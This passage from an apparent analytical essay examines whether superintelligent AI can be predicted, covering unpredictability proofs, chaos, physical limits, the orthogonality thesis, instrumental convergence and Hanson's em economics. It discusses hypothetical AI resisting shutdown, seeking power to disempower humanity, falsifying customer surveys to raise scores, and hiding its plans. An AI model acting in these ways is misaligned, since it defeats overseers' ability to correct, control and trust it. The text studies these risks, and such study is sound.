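The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is less secure, because a person could predict a system's decisions if she had read its plans. In a companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy himself observes that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, though he thinks both could be beyond the smartest human. A chess player who could never have found a checkmate twelve moves deep may be able to follow it once a program has printed it out. She can then predict the next twelve moves without being any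 better at chess, provided the program plays the moves it printed.

A predictor could also run a second copy of the system. Anyone with another Deep Blue, set up in the same way and given the same position, could see the move before the first machine played it. Defenders of Vinge's principle can reply that the person and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue, so the principle still holds. That is a fair reply, but it limits the principle to people working without such help. A copy of a superintelligence would also be a superintelligence, so running one to find out whether the original was safe would already mean taking much of the risk.

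Speed raises a similar problem. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Someone who did the same calculation by hand, at one position a minute without sleep, would need about 68,000 years to find the same move. In one sense she would have made the same decision as Deep Blue, but nobody would call her as good at chess. The proof must require that predictions arrive in time to be useful.

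A system can be smarter overall without being smarter at each decision. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates White as winning until its search reaches the point where the game ends because fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. A much weaker player who knew of this flaw could predict the mistake.

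With these restrictions, the proof shows that an unaided person could not predict, in time, every decision of a system that makes those decisions better than she does. This seems correct but adds little to the Deep Blue argument.

Yampolskiy repeated the definition and the proof without change in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He has since put more weight on the problem of copies. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of one of his talks, he argued that nobody can forecast a smarter agent's actions without running it, often until it is too late for safety. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he believed humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence, and he urged developers to build narrow AI instead. Unpredictable actions alone don't establish that control is lost, since a passenger who cannot predict a driver's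 turns may still be able to tell him where to go. Yampolskiy's conclusion in his 2019 paper was milder. He wrote that nobody could make AI completely safe, but that people could make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposed measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, whose work he cites, calculate it by multiplying each hypothesis's new probability by log<sub>2</sub>(new probability / old probability) and adding up the results.

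Suppose an observer thinks an anonymous online player is equally likely to be a master or a beginner. She then sees a move that masters play nine times as often as beginners. Her probability that the player is a master rises from 50% to 90%. The surprise is 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

The answer depends on which beliefs the observer counts. If she counts her beliefs about whether the player is a master, and already knew that he was, the same move produces zero surprise. If she counts her beliefs about the move itself, and had thought thirty moves equally likely, the surprise is 4.9 bits. Yampolskiy did not specify which beliefs he meant. He also offered, without deriving it, a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The rule fails for beliefs about chess moves,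 because an observer who thinks all thirty equally likely gets 4.9 bits of surprise whether the player is Kasparov, Mr. G or someone rolling dice.

### Strategies that nobody thought of

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. The term is relative to a domain, meaning a type of problem with its own set of options. For a chess novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because she can list every legal move but cannot imagine every strategy it might use. The program is still easily containable in the room, since she knows it will not reach out and upset the board.

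A program that is worse than people overall might still surprise them by searching among possibilities they find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about AI programs doing surprising things could be of this kind. An unforeseen strategy is therefore only weak evidence that a system is smarter than the people it surprised.

He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when it uses facts that people don't know, so that they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century would understand how running river water over the walls could cool a house. But a drawing of an air conditioner would give him no reason to think it could cool anything, because he would not know how pressure affects boiling and condensation. The machine lets a fluid evaporate indoors, which absorbs heat, and then compresses the vapour so that it gives up the heat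 outside.

All of this requires what Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a rich domain, in which more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because it has fewer than 6,000 positions and a person who has learned the basic strategy already plays perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against her, and she could list in advance the squares it might choose in any position. It might still surprise her by picking a corner when an edge would have been as good, but the result would be the same.

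A problem can also be too hard to be rich. If someone has to guess a random forty-digit number, and each wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong, they can't work their way closer to the answer. A superintelligence could guess faster than a person, but its guesses would be no better, and it would almost certainly fail. Extra intelligence makes a difference on problems that are neither solved nor hopeless.

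Yudkowsky warns against treating any domain as closed. A computer that plays noughts and crosses is also a physical object in a building with people in it. If it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and reach the internet, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. An opponent who considered only the nine squares would miss this possibility, even though the game itself is simple.

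Uncontainability makes it harder to say what a superintelligence could not do, which is a reason to expect it to succeed. It also means that success could have consequences nobody predicted. Someone can correctly predict that Kasparov will win a chess game without knowing whether a particular bishop will still be on the board at the end, because a win is compatible with a vast number of final positions. Asking what a superintelligence would do to humanity may be like asking about the bishop, because unless its goal concerns humans directly, what happens to them depends on how it achieves that goal.

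### Hard calls and easy calls

In "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that successful forecasting means finding the parts of the future that are easy to predict. In a passage quoted by the blogger Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they give the example of a lottery ticket, which will almost certainly lose even though nobody knows which numbers the buyer will choose or which will come up. Likewise, an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will go.

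Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to several predictions, including that Stockfish will beat the reader at chess, that artificial minds will exceed human ones, and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Other easy calls are that a superintelligence would not dutifully serve its creators and that it would repurpose the Earth in a way that left no survivors. How it would defeat humanity is a hard call. The authors accept that easy calls sometimes fail. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her aircraft broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived.

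It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose and an ice cube will melt, because almost every combination of numbers loses and almost every arrangement of the molecules at that temperature is liquid water. Neither outcome requires anyone to aim for it. A Stockfish win is predictable for a different reason. Hardly any random series of chess moves beats a competent opponent, but Stockfish finds the few that do, and an observer can predict this only because she knows that it searches for winning moves. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics implies almost as much confidence as we have in a natural law. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to.

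### What the system wants

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov's goals. Unless someone knows a superintelligence's goals, predicting that it will achieve them reveals very little about the future.

Suppose a master is rated 800 points above a child, and there is a 20% chance that he is trying to lose. If he is as good at losing on purpose as he is at winning, his chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 79%. A far stronger player with the same chance of trying to lose would still win no more than 80% of the time. Similarly, if a superintelligence were certain to succeed but had ten equally likely goals, each leading to a different future, an observer would have about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and making the system more capable would not reduce that uncertainty.

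A forecaster might also choose the goal after seeing the outcome. After thirty coin tosses, anyone can claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. That claim would fit any sequence, so it predicts nothing. A forecaster has to name the goal beforehand, based on how developers trained the system or how it has behaved in the past.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that observers may also need to know a system's goal more exactly as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a company trains a system to raise its customer satisfaction scores. A weak system might answer complaints more politely, whether its goal was satisfied customers or high scores. A much stronger system whose only goal was high scores might falsify the survey. An observer who had never needed to tell the two goals apart would then predict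 the wrong outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want, and they compare the problem to aliens trying to foresee, millions of years ago, that humans would come to love ice cream. Their prediction of extinction needs only the more limited claim that nearly all the goals a superintelligence might end up with are incompatible with human survival. If so, extinction would be easy to predict in the same way that a lottery ticket losing is. But a lottery has a known number of combinations, all equally likely, and nobody has a comparable list of the goals that training might produce. Developers also don't pick goals at random, since they train systems towards behaviour that people approve of. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this training makes a goal compatible with human survival likely or only slightly less unlikely, and a better estimate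 of the system's intelligence would not settle that.

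## The view that physics and general theories of agents allow prediction

An outsider who knows nothing about a superintelligence's goals or design can still predict some things about it, because it will be bound by the laws of physics. For example, it will not send a question to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, and get an answer within eight years, since light takes more than four years each way. People who think outsiders can predict a good deal start from such limits on what a system could do, then add general theories about how agents with goals behave to predict what it would do.

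### What no system could do

Some people discussing Vinge's ideas argued that anything the laws of physics allow would become possible after the singularity, so nobody needed to think about it further. Nielsen replied in 1998 that this would still leave a lot to work out, because nobody knows exactly what the laws allow.

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. That is a strong reason to think no system will ever signal faster than light, however intelligent it is. In 1982, two groups of physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover new limits on a superintelligence without new physics or knowing how to build one.

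In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a physical limit on how fast any computer could run. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can change from one state to a clearly different one at most 2*E*/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is a constant of nature equal to about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. To reach that rate, it would have to convert all of its mass into energy, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion, with a temperature of roughly a billion degrees.

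Some problems would be too hard even for that machine. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to solve. A supercomputer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second could solve problems up to size 84 in a year. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is more than 10<sup>32</sup> times faster, could solve problems only up to size 193 in the same time.

Nielsen's example of such a problem was Succinct Circuit Value, the task of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, which seems to be an overstatement. Most specialists would expect quantum computers to have the same limit, but nobody has proved that they do.

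These results apply to methods that must give exact answers in every case, and a superintelligence would rarely need such a method. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest route through any set of ten thousand towns, but existing programs routinely find routes only a percent or so longer. Nielsen admitted that the limits he could prove were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social and political institutions would change.

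### Pinball

Chaos looks like a more useful limit on prediction, because many everyday systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes worthless even if the forecaster knows all the rules. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, uses a simplified pinball table to show how quickly this happens.

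The table has three fixed disks of radius *R*, at least a distance *L* apart, and a ball that bounces between them without friction. Suppose two possible paths for the ball are parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, and the directions its edge faces at those points differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this difference, so the angle between the paths after the bounce is at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. If *R* is 2 cm and *L* is 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

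An error of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, since 5<sup>12</sup> is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one might miss it. The factor of 5 is an underestimate because it leaves out the distance already between the paths when they reach the disk. Including that distance makes the factor at least 6, and the forecast fails about one bounce sooner.

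Heninger also claims that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would prevent anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, which seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely anyone can fix an object's position and momentum together, and it matters much less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the quantum limit is roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. But that precision would add only about ten bounces to the forecast, so Heninger's conclusion still holds, with a larger number of predictable bounces.

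*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports the same pattern in an equation that squares each value and then subtracts 1.9 to get the next. At one step per second and with a starting error of 10<sup>−10</sup>, forecasts stayed reasonably accurate for 49 seconds. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extended this to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

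In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) draw the milder conclusion that even unlimited intelligence can't improve performance at some tasks beyond a certain point. They point out that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Climate records can be used to predict how often it will rain in London in June, but not whether it will rain on a particular day next June. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

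### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger noticed that professional pinball players do very well despite the chaos. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the disks. In several replies to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, readers treated this as a refutation, reasoning that if human players can avoid the unpredictable part of the table, being unable to predict the ball doesn't limit how many points they can score.

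One reader argued that fast reactions can replace long forecasts. The hot gas inside an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems correct its position so quickly that they never have to predict it far ahead. The same reader listed ways to get a high score without predicting the ball, such as opening the back of the machine with a credit card or paying an expert to play.

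*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from making effective plans, it should prevent humans from making them too, yet humans do make them. Chaos would hold a superintelligence to roughly the human level only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown that they have. In a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another reader observed that a system looking for a plan can choose one that does not depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

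I think these replies are right. Chaos does let an outsider firmly predict some limits on what a superintelligence could foresee. A superintelligence that doesn't interfere with the atmosphere will not know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months away. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days. But we can't infer from this limit whether the system could take over a government. The same paper accepts that a chess player who found a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

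### What known physics permits

Outsiders can also use physics to work out what a superintelligence could do. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler began to describe a method he called exploratory engineering, which aims to show that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it. Engineers using this method rely only on well-tested physics, leave large margins for error, and choose designs that are easy to analyse, even if they are clumsy. If such a design would work, anyone with much better tools should be able to do at least as well.

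Spaceflight is a good example of this kind of reasoning. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. By the rocket equation, the rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does when empty, so about 88% of its launch weight must be propellant. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. Decades before anyone achieved spaceflight, an outsider could use this equation to see that it was possible, but not to predict who would get there first or when.

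Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* applied the method to machines that would build things molecule by molecule. His designs included a desktop factory that could make about its own weight in products every hour, and computers that would perform around 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second per watt. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. In 2006, a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform.

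Living things set lower bounds on what technology could achieve. A bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes, so molecular machines that reproduce are possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is possible on that little power.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds varies widely between abilities. It is small for local weather, where existing forecasts are useful for about ten days and the limit is about sixteen. It is much larger for computing. One of Drexler's computers running on 100 kilowatts would perform about 10<sup>21</sup> instructions a second, while Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is nearly 30 powers of ten higher. The two figures count slightly different things, but even correcting by a factor of a million would leave a gap of more than 20 powers of ten.

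Nobody has calculated a useful upper or lower bound on the abilities that worry people most. Two readers of Heninger's pinball essay disagreed over whether a superintelligence could design a deadly virus by thought alone, a question the laws of physics don't settle. One held that it would need a great many laboratory experiments. The other pointed out that people have designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, and suspected that some level of intelligence would be enough to design a virus too.

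### Goals that do not depend on intelligence

A complete list of a superintelligence's abilities would not be enough to predict how it would use them. Its choices might be predictable if any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and act on it. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1998. He expected superintelligences to be better than humans at working out the ultimate good, if there is one, and more likely to be motivated by it. He later abandoned this view and became one of its best-known opponents.

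The opposing view is that intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". He had already illustrated it in 1998 with a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a superintelligence, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

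A chess program gives a simple reason to believe the thesis, because its skill at finding moves doesn't limit which result it can pursue. The program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search for losing moves just as deeply as it searched for winning ones.

The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also addresses only which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Its main consequence for forecasters is that they cannot infer from a system's intelligence whether it will be kind or cruel.

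### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. If this is right, an outsider could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the claim in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while off.

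Bostrom's 2012 paper listed five means that would be useful for a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives the example of a system with an especially harmless goal, calculating the digits of π. Even if it wanted nothing else, the system would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, since it could then calculate more digits.

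With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has final goals and chooses the actions it expects to achieve them best.
2. For most final goals, and in most situations, certain means (such as staying in operation and having more resources) make success more likely.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this and to obtain those means at an acceptable cost.
4. Nothing else that it cares about outweighs the benefit.
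5. The system will therefore probably pursue those means, whatever its final goals are.

Premise 2 is hard to deny for at least some of the means on Bostrom's list. Premise 1 restricts the argument to a particular kind of system. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this restriction explicit. It claims only that suitably strategic and intelligent agents, engaged in suitable kinds of planning, would by default have incentives to gain and keep power. Premise 4 often goes unstated, and much of the recent criticism is about it.

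### What an agent with random goals would do

Several researchers have tried to make the phrase "most final goals" precise. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, then ask which actions are best under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states. It reaches the first by letting someone switch it off, and if it stays on, it can choose any of the other three. If the states have different rewards, assigned at random, each is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If the machine could choose from 99 states by staying on, that would be best in 99 cases out of 100, without any assumption that the machine fears being switched off.

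The result applies to machines that always choose the best possible action. Turner and colleagues left systems that learn from training to later work. They also assumed that "most" rewards are a sensible stand-in for the rewards a real system would have.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found a much weaker effect in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He supposed that the strength of a superintelligence's desire for each possible outcome is set independently at random. He found that it would then tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies, at best, weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

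The preference for leaving less to chance arises because averages are seldom extreme. Suppose the strengths of an agent's desires for four outcomes are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The agent can choose the first outcome, choose the second, or toss a coin between the third and fourth. The coin toss is worth the average of two desires, so its value is less likely to be very high than that of a single outcome. It is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each certain outcome. This difference would be a poor basis for predicting any particular choice.

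Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are independent of one another, which may make convergence look weaker than it is, because realistic desires come in patterns. An agent that prefers eleven paperclips to ten probably prefers twelve to eleven, and more resources usually help with any goal of that kind. But the paperclip example assumes something about what training would produce, and Gallow was trying to find out what follows without such assumptions.

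### When power is a useful guide

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less than Gallow about how goals are distributed. In his model, every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants, every pattern of desires is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Desires for different outcomes need not be independent. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability.

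Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any result the other position offers, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even take a small risk to reach it.

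An agent that survives can always do nothing, which has roughly the same results as being dead, so survival rarely reduces its options and usually adds to them. Free information is similar, because an agent can ignore anything it learns. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, proved in the 1960s that free information never makes an agent of this kind worse off in expectation.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, it is obviously worth having. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary and that real choices seldom fit them, since most actions give up some possibilities to gain others. He then proves that no broader measure can rank every pair of positions by how much power they give in a way that predicts which one an agent with random goals would choose.

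His proof uses two kinds of power that nobody can compare without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

| The agent's goals | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
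|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is perfect and nine are worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of agent a superintelligence is cannot predict its choice, even knowing that it would like as much power as possible.

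The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less about one in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This seems to me the most useful result in the debate, because it makes the prediction depend partly on how much power a system could realistically gain, which outsiders can study.

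He does not claim that future AI systems will have random goals. Their goals might predictably make them uninterested in power, or make their power harmless. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Agents that care about more than one thing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. An agent that does pursue some power may still not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people want money but very few want to rule the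 world.

The usual reply is that AI systems may not share these scruples, since training often gives them the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that a small error in a system's goals would not make it a threat. A system that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. To be a threat, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything.

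He doubts that modern systems will go wrong so badly, because language models understand moral reasons much better than those simple agents did. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

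This test is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests. It shows that the model knows which answer people would approve of, and those who worry about a capable system with bad goals expect it to know this too. Thorstad himself notes that such a system would have no reason to announce its plans. His more limited conclusion, that the leading arguments have not shown that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, doesn't depend on the test.

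*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) questions premise 1. It argues that instrumental convergence scenarios treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Evolved agents such as humans do not maximise any single measure of value, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be equally flexible. It adds that AI systems learn from texts that express many different human goals.

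The human comparison only partly supports the critics. People are inconsistent and have many goals, yet nearly all of them try to stay alive and most would like more money. An outsider who predicted this about a random stranger would usually be right. The comparison does undermine the prediction that an agent would sacrifice everything else for such things. It does not show what developers will build, however. A company that wants a system to finish difficult projects without supervision may train it to pursue a goal more persistently than most people do.

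### Expansion and competition

Bostrom made a far more specific prediction in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space, and that its colonies would spread in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, which is a small part of the galaxy's history.

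This prediction makes claims about both what a system could do and what it would do. Physics permits travel at such speeds, and a system with almost any large-scale goal could use the matter and energy of other stars. A system whose only goal was to keep one building clean might not seek them, although according to the instrumental convergence thesis even this system could seek more resources to protect the building. The prediction therefore depends on the strong form of instrumental convergence that Thorstad criticises.

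This view must also explain why astronomers have seen no sign of expanding alien colonies. Vinge had suggested that alien civilisations past their own singularities might be too strange for humans to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, since he expected such civilisations to spread. If he was right, superintelligence must be very rare in the part of the universe that astronomers can see, or too recent for its effects to have reached Earth. The alternative is that superintelligences exist elsewhere but do not spread.

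Bostrom added that if there were several independent, competing superintelligences, it should be possible to predict some of their behaviour using economics. Hanson has taken this approach furthest. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* considers a world in which companies can scan human brains and run the scans as software, and he calls these emulated brains ems. He chose ems partly because they would have human minds, so existing social science would still apply.

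Hanson's prediction about wages shows how the method works. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour, and employers pay $10 an hour for its work. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people keep making copies. As the number of workers rises, wages fall until they are close to $1 and copying is no longer profitable. Hanson concludes that most ems would earn barely enough to pay for their existence, while the economy grew extremely fast, perhaps doubling every month or so.

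Hanson argues that ems could not prevent this by refusing to let anyone copy them, because selection would favor those that agreed. If 999 ems out of 1,000 refuse, and copies of the remaining one double in number every month, there will be 1,024 of those copies after ten months, more than all the others. An outsider therefore doesn't need to know what a typical em wanted at the start to predict that most ems will be willing to let people copy them. In his 1998 discussion with colleagues, Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might give one of the simple predictions that humans could make about superintelligences, as insects do about humans.

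Selection is also a reply to critics who doubt that AI systems will have consistent goals. If many systems compete, those that happen to gather resources and copy themselves will become common, even if none of them plans to. But the argument fails if one system gains control of everything or governments effectively restrict copying. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several competing agents. Hanson's detailed forecasts would also be much less reliable for minds unlike human ones, and he expected the age of ems to last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

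### What each prediction needs

Physics alone can be used to predict what is possible or impossible, but not which of the possible things a superintelligence will do. For example, no superintelligence will signal faster than light, and molecular machines can copy themselves. If the physics is right, these claims hold even for a system with confused goals or none. Thomson's estimate of the Sun's age relied on the best physics of his day and was still badly wrong, but relativity has passed far more tests than his assumptions about the Sun's fuel did.

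An outsider can predict that a system will resist being switched off, protect its goals or accept near-absolute power only if the system is a fairly coherent goal-seeker, meaning that it compares outcomes and acts consistently on the comparison. The outsider doesn't need to know the system's goal, but does need some reason to think that it isn't an unusual one, such as an aversion to power. Hanson's predictions can hold for less coherent systems, but they require more competition between systems.

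Whether people would be worse off depends on the system's goals. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who all like the same toppings and would all go along with anything one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off for it. One person's power threatens the others only if they want different things and refuse to give way. To know whether a superintelligence's power would threaten humans, someone would have to know its goals, and its builders may seem the most likely to know them.

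## The view that only those able to build a superintelligence could guess

According to the builders-only claim, only those able to build a superintelligence could guess what it can and will do. The strongest argument for this is that a system's behaviour follows from its design, so nobody can predict the behaviour without understanding a design that would work. For example, two equally able superintelligences could behave completely differently if their designs gave them different goals. Anyone who understood a working design could build the system, given enough money and hardware. Everyone else has to extrapolate from the minds they already know, which are all products of evolution.

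Someone in 1850 trying to predict how a flying machine would handle a gust of wind would have had the same difficulty. The answer depends on whether the wings flap or stay fixed, and someone who didn't know which design could work would probably have imagined wings that flap like a bird's.

Of the people in Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky came closest to claiming that only those able to build a superintelligence could make guesses about it, although he set a test for arguments rather than for the people making them.

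### Explaining an argument to a blank-slate AI

Yudkowsky held that anyone who argues about life after the singularity must be able to explain the argument to a "blank-slate AI", a program that starts with none of the assumptions people share. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence would soon get bored with human affairs and leave people alone. A human listener knows what boredom is and accepts, without noticing, the assumption that a superintelligence would feel it. To explain the prediction to the program, the person would have to define boredom, perhaps as a reward that shrinks when an activity is repeated, and then say why a superintelligence would have it. Humans may have evolved boredom because it pushed their ancestors to look for new opportunities, but a designed system has no such ancestors. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would hand its tedious work to simpler subprograms.

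In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrows a later example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would notice, and didn't ask what an insect-like alien with a separate evolutionary history would find attractive.

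The test is good at exposing assumptions like these, but people can pass it without being able to build a superintelligence. For example, Hanson's argument that ems willing to be copied would come to outnumber the rest is easy to program, since the program only has to count copies. An argument can also pass the test and be wrong, because a person can program a false assumption as easily as a true one.

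Yudkowsky based his own guesses on a specific design from his long document *Coding a Transhuman AI* for a "seed AI", a program that might begin far below human ability and improve itself. He expected a program that could only speed up its existing code to run out of improvements and stall until it understood its own architecture, meaning how its parts worked together, and could design new abilities for itself. He then expected it to pass human level quickly. If it had just the wrong amount of computing power, it might stay at human level for a while, but he thought this would last ten years at most.

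These forecasts are much more specific than physics or general theories of agents could provide, but they apply only if somebody builds a system of that kind. The leading AI systems of 2026 developed differently. They are neural networks, which companies improved for years mainly with more computing power, more data and better training methods, with human researchers in charge. A forecaster who knows one design in detail can become too confident if she forgets that others are possible.

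### Makers' knowledge

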